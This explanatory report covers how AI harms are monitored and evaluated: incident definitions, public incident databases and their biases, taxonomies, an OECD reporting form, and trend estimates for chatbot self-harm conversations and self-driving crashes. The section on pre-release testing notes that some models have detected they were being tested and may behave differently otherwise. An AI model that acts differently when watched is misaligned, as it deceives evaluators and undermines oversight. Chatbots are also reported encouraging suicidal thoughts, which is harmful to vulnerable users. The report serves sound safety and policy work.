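# Monitoring and evaluating the harms of AI, and using the findings to reduce them

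## What does it mean to monitor and evaluate the harms of AI?

Monitoring the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) means continuously collecting information on how AI systems behave once people use them and what harm they do. Evaluating those harms means judging how large a risk is, or whether a measure against it works. The harms include injuries, lost money, unfair decisions and psychological distress. Aviation, nuclear power and drug safety have long had monitoring systems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) credit these systems with improving safety, and find that AI still lacks both the institutions to collect consistent reports and the methods to interpret them.

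### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers already test their models before release by scoring their answers to a range of tasks and asking people to try to provoke them into misbehaving. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call this work valuable but inherently limited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for CAISSI (then called CAISI), the AI testing and standards centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of what real users type. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so one good answer in a test guarantees little about later answers. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently the rest of the time.

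Some harm comes from the way a model fits into a larger product or workplace. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified six mechanisms by which using AI leads to harm. It warns that safety measures aimed only at the model could neglect the harms that come from integrating it into a larger system.

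Better tests would catch more of this, but people can only write tests for failures they have thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to attacks, uses and emergent behaviours that nobody anticipated. Reports from real use do not have the same limit. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a main benefit of reporting systems is that they can reveal new sources of risk without a regulator having to specify in advance which harms to look for. The next round of tests can then include what monitoring finds.

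### From event to remedy

Getting from a harmful event to a lasting remedy takes seven steps: detect, record, count, investigate, recommend, fix, and check the fix. An invented case shows what each step involves.

A chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about non-prescription medicines. It rents the underlying model from an AI company and connects it to its own product list. Before the launch, staff ask the chatbot 500 questions, and a pharmacist approves every answer. Some months later, the chain starts selling a double-strength version of a children's painkiller syrup alongside the original. Parents who ask about doses rarely say which bottle they have, and the chatbot gives them the dose for the weaker syrup, so some children who take the stronger one get twice as much painkiller as they should.

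*Detect.* A nurse on a poison helpline takes a third call in one week about the same syrup, and each parent mentions the chatbot. No automatic alarm has gone off, because the chatbot's answers look fluent and sensible. It is realistic for a person to catch the problem instead. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

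*Record.* The nurse tells the chain, and someone there saves the conversations, the chatbot version and that day's product list, and records what happened to the children. If they wait a month, an update may have overwritten much of this information.

The chain counts the chatbot's April conversations about children's doses and finds 20,000. Hospitals and the helpline know of ten overdoses that followed from them.

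*Investigate.* An investigator traces the overdoses back to the conditions that made them possible, which is called root cause analysis. One technical condition is that nothing in the chatbot's instructions requires it to ask about strength. Another condition, an organisational one, is that the purchasing department added the new syrup without telling the people who run the chatbot, so nobody repeated the 500 questions.

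The investigator recommends that the chatbot ask which bottle the parent is holding, that every change to the medicine list trigger a new test, and that the AI company warn its other pharmacy customers.

*Fix.* The chain carries out the first two proposals in May. Both are mitigations, meaning measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. A law on the labelling of syrups would also be a mitigation. Refunding the parents would be a proper response, but it would not be a mitigation.

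*Check the fix.* In June, overdoses fall from ten to six, even though the chatbot has become more popular and holds 60,000 conversations about children's doses. The number of conversations is the exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm to occur. Harm divided by exposure gives the harm rate, which has fallen from five overdoses per 10,000 conversations to one. The fix mostly worked, but the remaining six cases deserve their own investigation.

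The sequence can break at any point. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that "without tracking failures, we can't fix them". But Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. If the pharmacy had stopped at the third step, it would have had an accurate count of poisoned children but done nothing to prevent more poisonings.

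### Who does the work

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses "developer" for whoever built or supplied the technology, in this story the AI company, and "deployer" for whoever chose it and put it to use, here the pharmacy chain. Users and other people affected by a system are often the first to notice a problem. Database editors turn news stories and public submissions into searchable records. Regulators can require companies to report and can penalise them. Government testing institutes, such as CAISSI or the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models and work on methods of measurement. Investigators independent of the company concerned reconstruct particular events.

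Scientific panels assess the evidence as a whole. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the United Nations and other bodies each named a representative to its advisory panel. The report finds that current tests often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

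None of these actors has all the information. The AI company may not know that one of its customers sells syrup, and the nurse cannot see the chatbot's logs.

### What counts as an incident

Counting AI incidents requires deciding what qualifies as one, and the two best-known definitions differ on whether harm must actually have happened.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The harm may be to people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If the same harms could plausibly follow but have not, the OECD uses the term AI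 hazard. Under this definition, hazards include near misses, which are events that caused no harm but could easily have done so.

The AI Incident Database uses a different definition. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. Harms are "alleged" because the database records what public sources report without ruling on whether they are right. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then the safeguard worked.

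One of the guide's examples shows the difference well. A fraudster uses AI to imitate someone's voice, the victim is about to transfer the money, and a bank employee steps in. The AI Incident Database counts an incident. Under the OECD's definition no money has gone and the event is a hazard. (Even that is open to argument. The OECD includes psychological harm, and a victim who believed that a relative was in danger may already have suffered some.)

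The choice of definition affects trends as well as totals. Suppose fraudsters make 100 such attempts a year, all of them documented. Bank staff stop 30 in the first year and, after training, 70 in the second. Incidents fall from 70 to 30 under the OECD's definition but stay at 100 under the database's. The OECD's count falls because the banks prevented more of the harm, while the database's stays level because fraudsters tried just as often. Both counts are correct, but a reader who compares them without knowing the definitions may conclude that one is wrong.

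The database also has a separate category, called issues, for dangers that have not yet produced an event, such as when a paper shows that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that a backlog of such material built up in the two years after the database's launch because its definition of an incident was too "eventy" to include it. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers both the theoretical attack and the interrupted bank transfer.

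There is a good case for collecting near misses, because they can expose the same weaknesses as accidents before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The drawback is the number of reports someone has to read. Legal duties to report are mostly narrower than either definition.

### Two meanings of evaluation

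People who work on AI use "evaluation" for two activities. In the laboratories it usually means testing a model by giving it tasks under set conditions and scoring the results, as when the pharmacist approved 500 answers. In public health and public policy it means judging, from data on what has happened, whether a problem is growing or whether a measure against it works, as in the comparison of April with June.

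The second kind is hard to do with only a count of incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often a system does harm per use, how much people use it, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. A rise in the count may come from any of these. A count of zero doesn't prove that a system is harmless, since harm may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

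Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure in conversations where Americans turn to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm increased. The share is more useful for judging whether safeguards improved, and the total for planning health services to deal with the consequences.

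These numbers are rough because they are based on figures that OpenAI published for ChatGPT, applied to every other chatbot. The failure rates also come from OpenAI's tests on what it called "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. The direction of change is more believable than the estimated totals, which are in the millions. The estimate also shows how the two kinds of evaluation depend on each other, because this judgement about harm in the world is based partly on scores from a company's own tests.

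### Acute and diffuse harm

The overdoses in the pharmacy case were acute harms. Each had a date and a victim, and someone could report it. Diffuse harms build up slowly, or spread so thinly over many people that no single moment stands out. For example, a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot instead may be harmed without any newsworthy incident.

Incident reports rarely show this kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute, alarming and legally visible events, and that growing dependency or subtle persuasion seldom produces anything to report. It also found no accounts from children themselves, because every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

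*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives several reasons why accumulative harms are overlooked. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a supportive reply may look entirely appropriate to a reviewer who cannot see that it belongs to a harmful pattern. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. If a user grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be adding to the loneliness, or the user may be turning to it because they are lonely, and quite possibly both are true. Tests of single outputs cannot detect a process that takes months and differs from person to person.

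Record-keeping rules add to the problem. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors should file a source's findings as an issue when it offers only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events behind it. The OECD's wording, "series of events", allows small incidents to add up to a serious one, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated some 6,700 sexualised or otherwise intimate deepfake images an hour without the consent of the people in them. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while all of them together might score 4 or 5. A European Union rule already requires financial firms to group related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

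Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 2.4 million conversations involving self-harm went badly in 2024, but they found only two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, both of them suicides. The gap is so large because the database collects events that become public, and almost none of those conversations did.

For harms this private, or so common that they show up across a whole population, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. One survey they cite, from spring 2025, found that 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and that 12% used them for emotional support. These figures measure exposure, but finding out whether the companions left anyone worse off would require observing the same teenagers repeatedly and comparing them with a suitable group.

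## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

A few public databases hold most of what people outside AI companies know about particular incidents. The people who run them work from published material, mainly news, so an event that no journalist, court or regulator has written about is unlikely to be included. Methods for turning this material into entries differ quite a lot between databases, which affects what a count of entries means.

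### How an event becomes an entry

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event as Incident 1543 in the AI Incident Database.

Entries in this database start when a contributor submits a report, usually a news article, through a web form. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover other languages. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people.

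A human editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. The guide by Atherton and McGregor gives editors five questions. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts? To judge cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a company collects employee data to train an AI and the data leaks through an ordinary security failure, editors exclude the event because the AI didn't help cause the leak.

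The editor also searches for an existing entry on the same event. One incident can have many reports, so if a regulator later investigates the blocked ambulance, the editor would add the regulator's notice to Incident 1543 and the number of incidents would stay the same. For a new event, the editor writes a title and a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and records who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Many titles include the word "reportedly", because the harms are alleged. This work takes time, and Incident 1543 entered the database in May 2026 at the earliest, two months after the event.

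The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much faster because software does the reading. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
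2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
4. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
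5. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so the monitor could well count a regulator's notice about the ambulance as a second incident.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or potentially causes harm. This is broader than the OECD's definition because it includes potential harm. But the word "sudden" does not fit harms that build up over months well, and the definition excludes events that stay private.

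MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of harm, but collects no events of its own. The AI Incident Database has published a description of a language-model tool for this kind of sorting, which stores a short justification for every decision so that people can trace its mistakes. Its developers say that it still misclassifies some incidents. Such a tool can classify far more entries than human annotators can, but it cannot add events that the database missed.

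### Size and growth

The AI Incident Database numbers its entries in order, so its growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reported 101 new entry numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton reported 108 for the next three months. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April 2026. The editors added 148 more from May to July, ending with Incident 1618.

The OECD's monitor is roughly ten times as large. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it in spring 2026. In mid-September, its public site, *AIM*, showed a total of about 17,600. When its newest entry was two days more recent, the site showed about 17,000. Merged or reclassified entries might explain the drop. Because the total can fall as well as rise, anyone who cites it should give the date they looked it up.

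Much of the difference in size comes from what the monitor counts as a hazard. Of 17 entries from 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards, and seven of those recorded somebody warning about AI, calling for action or promising to slow down. These included a speech by China's minister of state security and an appeal by the UN's human rights chief. Atherton and McGregor's guide excludes forecasts and general criticism unless they document a concrete event. The monitor's hazard count therefore partly reflects how worried public figures are, and adding it to the incident count produces a total that is hard to interpret.

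### Sorting incidents by cause and by harm

A collection of 1,600 incidents is not much use until someone can find the ones that share a cause or a harm. There are taxonomies (systems of categories) for both.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong, and mark each label as "known" or "potential" depending on how sure they are. MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler and classifies problems by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they arose.

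The harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven risk domains and 24 subdomains.

The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* lists Amazon's experimental hiring tool as Incident 37. Amazon reportedly developed the tool between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants. It trained the tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and the tool allegedly showed gender bias in ranking candidates.

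Under GMF, the goal would be ranking applicants, the method would be machine learning from past résumés, and the failure would be distributional bias, meaning that the training data represented some groups much more than others. An annotator working only from press reports might mark that failure as "potential".

The résumés matter much less under CSET's taxonomy. The annotator would probably record discrimination, an intangible harm that falls under human rights, and would then have to decide whether it had occurred. That depends on whether recruiters relied on the experimental tool's scores to reject women, which a GMF annotator doesn't have to determine. The GMF labels would be more useful to an engineer looking for other systems with lopsided training data, while CSET's would be more useful to an equality regulator.

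The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies (CSET's, GMF and both of MIT's), mainly on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety may be useful, but they see conflicting definitions of an incident as a problem because legal duties depend on the definition.

They also note that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. The amount of work involved must be part of the reason. CSET's taxonomy has 70 fields, and two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Filling in every field for 1,618 incidents would take more than 226,000 judgements, and new incidents arrive every week. GMF has only 18 fields, but it requires technical details that a news story may not contain. Sidhu and colleagues also point out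 that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy based on the technology of ten years ago, but that constantly revising a taxonomy would make it impossible to compare one year with the next.

### A common form with 29 questions

If every country designs its own incident form, nobody will be able to combine the answers. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a shared format for the OECD, for both voluntary and compulsory reports. They argue that countries should agree on it before setting up their own schemes, because changing those schemes afterwards would be expensive.

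They started with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, its portal for product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others that they considered essential. The resulting 29 fall into eight groups:

| Group | Criteria | What they ask about, for example |
|---|---|---|
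| Incident metadata | 9 | title, date, country, who is reporting |
| Harm details | 4 | severity, type and amount of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | who was affected, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 4 | industry, how widely the system was in use |
| Data and input | 1 | whether training data played a part |
| AI model | 3 | whether the model, or several systems interacting, played a part |
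| Task and output | 2 | what the system did, and how autonomously |
| Other information | 3 | action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Only seven of the 29 questions are compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. Many questions offer a fixed set of answers, which makes the reports easier to compare. In the pharmacy case, the poison-helpline nurse and the AI company could both choose "physical" as the type of harm and "contributing factor" as the chatbot's role. The nurse could skip the optional questions about training data, which the company could answer.

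The short list of compulsory questions makes it easier for ordinary people to report, but it leaves the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional. Without these, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more of the questions compulsory.

In *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD expects a shared format to help governments spot high-risk systems sooner and learn from incidents in other countries. That will depend on people using the format. The OECD plans to let the public submit incidents to its monitor in this format, but its methodology still describes the submission process as under development.

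### Which harms get in

The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. Mengesha and colleagues explain why this subset is also not a fair sample. Before a harm appears in a database, it has to pass six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must survive and reach somebody willing to report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

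Disadvantages at each filter multiply. Suppose that 1,000 cases of shocking chatbot behaviour have a 90% chance of passing each filter, and 1,000 cases of unfair credit scoring have a 50% chance. About 530 of the chatbot cases would reach the database, but only 16 of the credit cases. These percentages are invented, but the cases resemble two examples from Mengesha and colleagues. They expect a high chance of inclusion for an American chatbot whose outrageous answer goes viral, and a low chance for a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. In the second example, no one can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

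The latest additions to the AI Incident Database fit this pattern. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political and civic influence operations. He put only 13 under the two headings that cover automated decisions by public institutions and harms involving jobs, pricing and profiling. Nobody knows the true proportions, so these figures cannot measure the bias. Still, faked videos probably don't outnumber unfair automated decisions by this much, since so many decisions about credit, benefits and jobs now involve software.

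Editors' interests also affect what gets recorded. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press for earlier cases. A map of the new entries would make Kosovo look unusually prone to AI harm, but the same effort in another small country might well turn up just as many cases.

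The number of entries doesn't show how many people were harmed, because one entry can cover a single family or thousands of users. In early 2026, scammers used AI-generated images of two missing dogs, Hazel and Archer, to get money for fake vet bills from two Florida families, and each dog has its own entry. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and a single entry covers all of them. Counting entries would therefore give the dog scams twice the weight of the bans, even though the bans reportedly affected far more people.

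The opposite error, several entries for one event, is common in the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw counts therefore overstated both the number of cases and how fast they rose. The monitor as a whole is probably less repetitive, because this is a single narrow topic that reporters return to with every new lawsuit.

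The same search of the AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for 2025. Six were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three were broader stories. One of the broader stories was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. With entries like that included, the estimated number of harms in the 12 matches was between 10,014 and 110,025.

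The monitor's software also mistakenly combines separate stories into one entry. An entry from 4 September 2026 covers both a security breach by OpenAI's agents and a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, apparently because both involved OpenAI.

All this makes trends in the databases hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares measure media attention. A theme's share can fall because reporters have moved on to something newer, even though the harm continues as before. Estimating the harm itself requires correcting for under-reporting and for how much people use AI.

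### Why the databases are still useful

A biased record is good enough for many questions. A hospital about to buy an AI navigation system for surgery can learn from Incident 1528, in which such a system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke, without knowing the national injury rate. It needs to know that this can happen and in what circumstances. The databases are well suited to this because each entry links to articles, court filings or official notices that describe the setting, the people involved and often the response.

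Public incident databases are also unusually broad. A car-safety regulator collects reports of crashes and a bank collects reports of fraud, but the AI Incident Database covers robotaxis, invented legal citations, wrongful arrests and a capsized navy support boat. This makes such databases among the best places to start for someone who wants to know what kinds of harm AI causes before choosing one to measure properly. Atherton's Kosovo entries are useful here too, because they preserve local reports that readers elsewhere would probably never have found.

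Mengesha and colleagues use the databases as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. They argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many other incidents go unreported. The argument is sound as long as someone first removes the duplicates and checks the allegations. In the self-harm search, three is a solid minimum for the number of publicly documented cases in 2025, but 77 would have been a poor one. The minimum can be far below the true number, but it is enough to refute a claim that a certain harm never happens.

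The companies whose products appear in these databases do not decide what goes in. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded two fatal crashes of Tesla cars with driver-assistance software active, along with reports that federal investigators had found Tesla withholding key data. A database that relied on voluntary reports from manufacturers might well have included none of this. But this independence is limited, because journalists often depend on what companies choose to disclose. The largest numbers in the self-harm search came partly from OpenAI's own statement. Without it, the database would have held only a handful of individual cases and no indication of how many other users were at risk.

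## How can anyone tell whether a harm is getting worse?

A count of recorded incidents mixes how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how much of that harm anyone reports. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Take an invented chatbot that helps people fill in their tax returns and sometimes makes a mistake that costs them money.

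| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 1 million | 4 million |
| Costly mistakes per million conversations (harm rate) | 100 | 50 |
| Costly mistakes in total | 100 | 200 |
| Share that reaches a database | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 40 |

The number of mistakes has doubled, but a chatbot user's risk in the second year is half what it was in the first. A journalist who sees only the recorded incidents could still truthfully write that they have quadrupled.

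Reporting habits can distort real collections of incidents just as badly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that the catalogue's counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplies the largest block of records, and companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible than others. A company that began to publish its failures would therefore seem to be getting worse.

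To separate the three factors, an analyst needs some idea of how much people use the system and how much harm went unrecorded.

### A question precise enough to answer

Mengesha and colleagues first define what to count, using a "monitoring question" with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their main case, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is that the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

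Small changes to a question's wording can change the answer. This question counts conversations, so a person who returns to the chatbot 30 times can be counted 30 times. A question about teenagers who died would be closer to what most people fear, but it would match too few records to show a trend.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues sort this evidence into four tiers:

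1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Excellent data on harm won't help much if exposure is guesswork.

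Comparing the two periods shows whether exposure rose or fell and whether the harm rate did. The combination gives one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising or flat | rising | urgent action and a search for causes |
| Mitigating | rising | falling or flat | keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | falling | rising or flat | protect the people still at risk |
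| Receding | falling or flat | falling | continue with current measures |

The name "mitigating" is slightly misleading. It can apply while more people are harmed every year, and in this simple grid it also covers a harm whose rate has not changed. A more careful version of the method treats any change of less than about 5% as flat and leaves such cases unclassified.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The few self-harm cases in the incident databases show that some private conversations went wrong, but they are useless for estimating how many.

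For that, Mengesha and colleagues combined figures from several sources:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were American.
2. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main generative AI sites fell from about 75% to 60% over the period. Scaling up to cover the other chatbots gives 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
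3. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For December 2025, that makes about 365,000 Americans a week.
4. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
5. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

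Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. The harm rate therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper prints this division the wrong way round, as 3/1.7. Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share, so exposure largely cancels out when the analyst divides harm by exposure to get the rate. If the 0.15% were ten times too high, both totals would also be ten times too high, but the rate would still fall from 0.60 to 0.33. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on three test scores, and user numbers only determine how much weight each month gets.

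Those scores come from deliberately difficult tests. They also count any response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, even if it does not encourage suicidal thoughts, which is another reason to think the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high.

The improvement itself is easier to believe, though perhaps not its size. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the share of acceptable answers rising from 87.4% for the August 2025 model to 93.3% for the October one on one self-harm test, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on another. OpenAI also estimated that the update cut undesired responses in real self-harm conversations by 65%. But when clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure, they found 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be a cut of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is right, and the August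 model was no better than GPT-4o, the harm rate for 2025 was only a little under a fifth lower than for 2024. All these measurements come from OpenAI, which makes the product.

### Do other chatbots behave like ChatGPT?

The calculation assumes they do, and the assumption matters more each year because ChatGPT's share of users has been falling. In May 2026, Google still had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

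One way to test the assumption is to replace it with a pessimistic one. Suppose ChatGPT had two thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025, and every other chatbot kept failing 60% of the time all year. The combined failure rate would be about 42% instead of 33%, still well below the 60% of 2024, and there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. So if OpenAI's own figures are roughly right, the overall failure rate fell even if its competitors made no progress.

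A harm can ease on average and still get worse for one group. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Such services are popular with teenagers, and their characters tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and these services separately, because harm could be escalating in either case while the overall trajectory is mitigating.

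### How sure is "mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To get these numbers, they assign each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double it. They chose 2 for harm, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million for 2025, and 1.5 for exposure, which gives a range of 8 to 18 million.

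A computer then draws random values from all four ranges many times and records the trajectory each time. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and stays roughly flat in the rest. To penalize disagreement, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and counts only the remaining 68% or so as classifiable. It divides that 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the original proportions and labels the other 32% "unclassifiable".

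The 31.6% therefore mostly reflects deliberate caution, rather than a one-in-three chance that the rate stayed the same. A falling rate is about six times as likely as a rising one.

These odds are no more reliable than the uncertainty factors, which Mengesha and colleagues call rough estimates. The draws also treat the four quantities as independent, although the harm figures were calculated from the exposure figures. More seriously, difficult tests may be a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and random draws cannot show whether they are.

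Annual totals can also hide a turning point. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 American conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). By July 2025 it was roughly 150,000. In December 2025 it was about 29,000, because the failure share had dropped to 8%. An official who saw only the annual figures would conclude that the problem had grown by two thirds, when by this estimate it had shrunk by about four fifths since the summer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period.

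### Where the data are better, and where they run out

Self-driving cars are an easier case, since American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage rather than injury. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 91% here, largely because they gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1.

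The mileage is less certain. The 2025 figure is extrapolated from milestones Waymo announced, and it depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which is 49% in one source and 68% in another. Using either share instead of the average gives a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds.

Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial companies suffered a data breach after a cyberattack that used AI. None of the sources separated these attacks from the rest, so the data could not show whether this harm was getting worse. An annual industry report showed breaches falling from 117 to 50 at large financial organisations but rising from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. The size of the organisation was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, so the fall may just reflect who contributed data that year.

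Exposure was even harder to measure. It would have to include failed attacks, but a bank that blocks an attack has little reason to announce it, and the attackers won't disclose it either. Without a trend for either harm or exposure, Mengesha and colleagues left the case unclassified.

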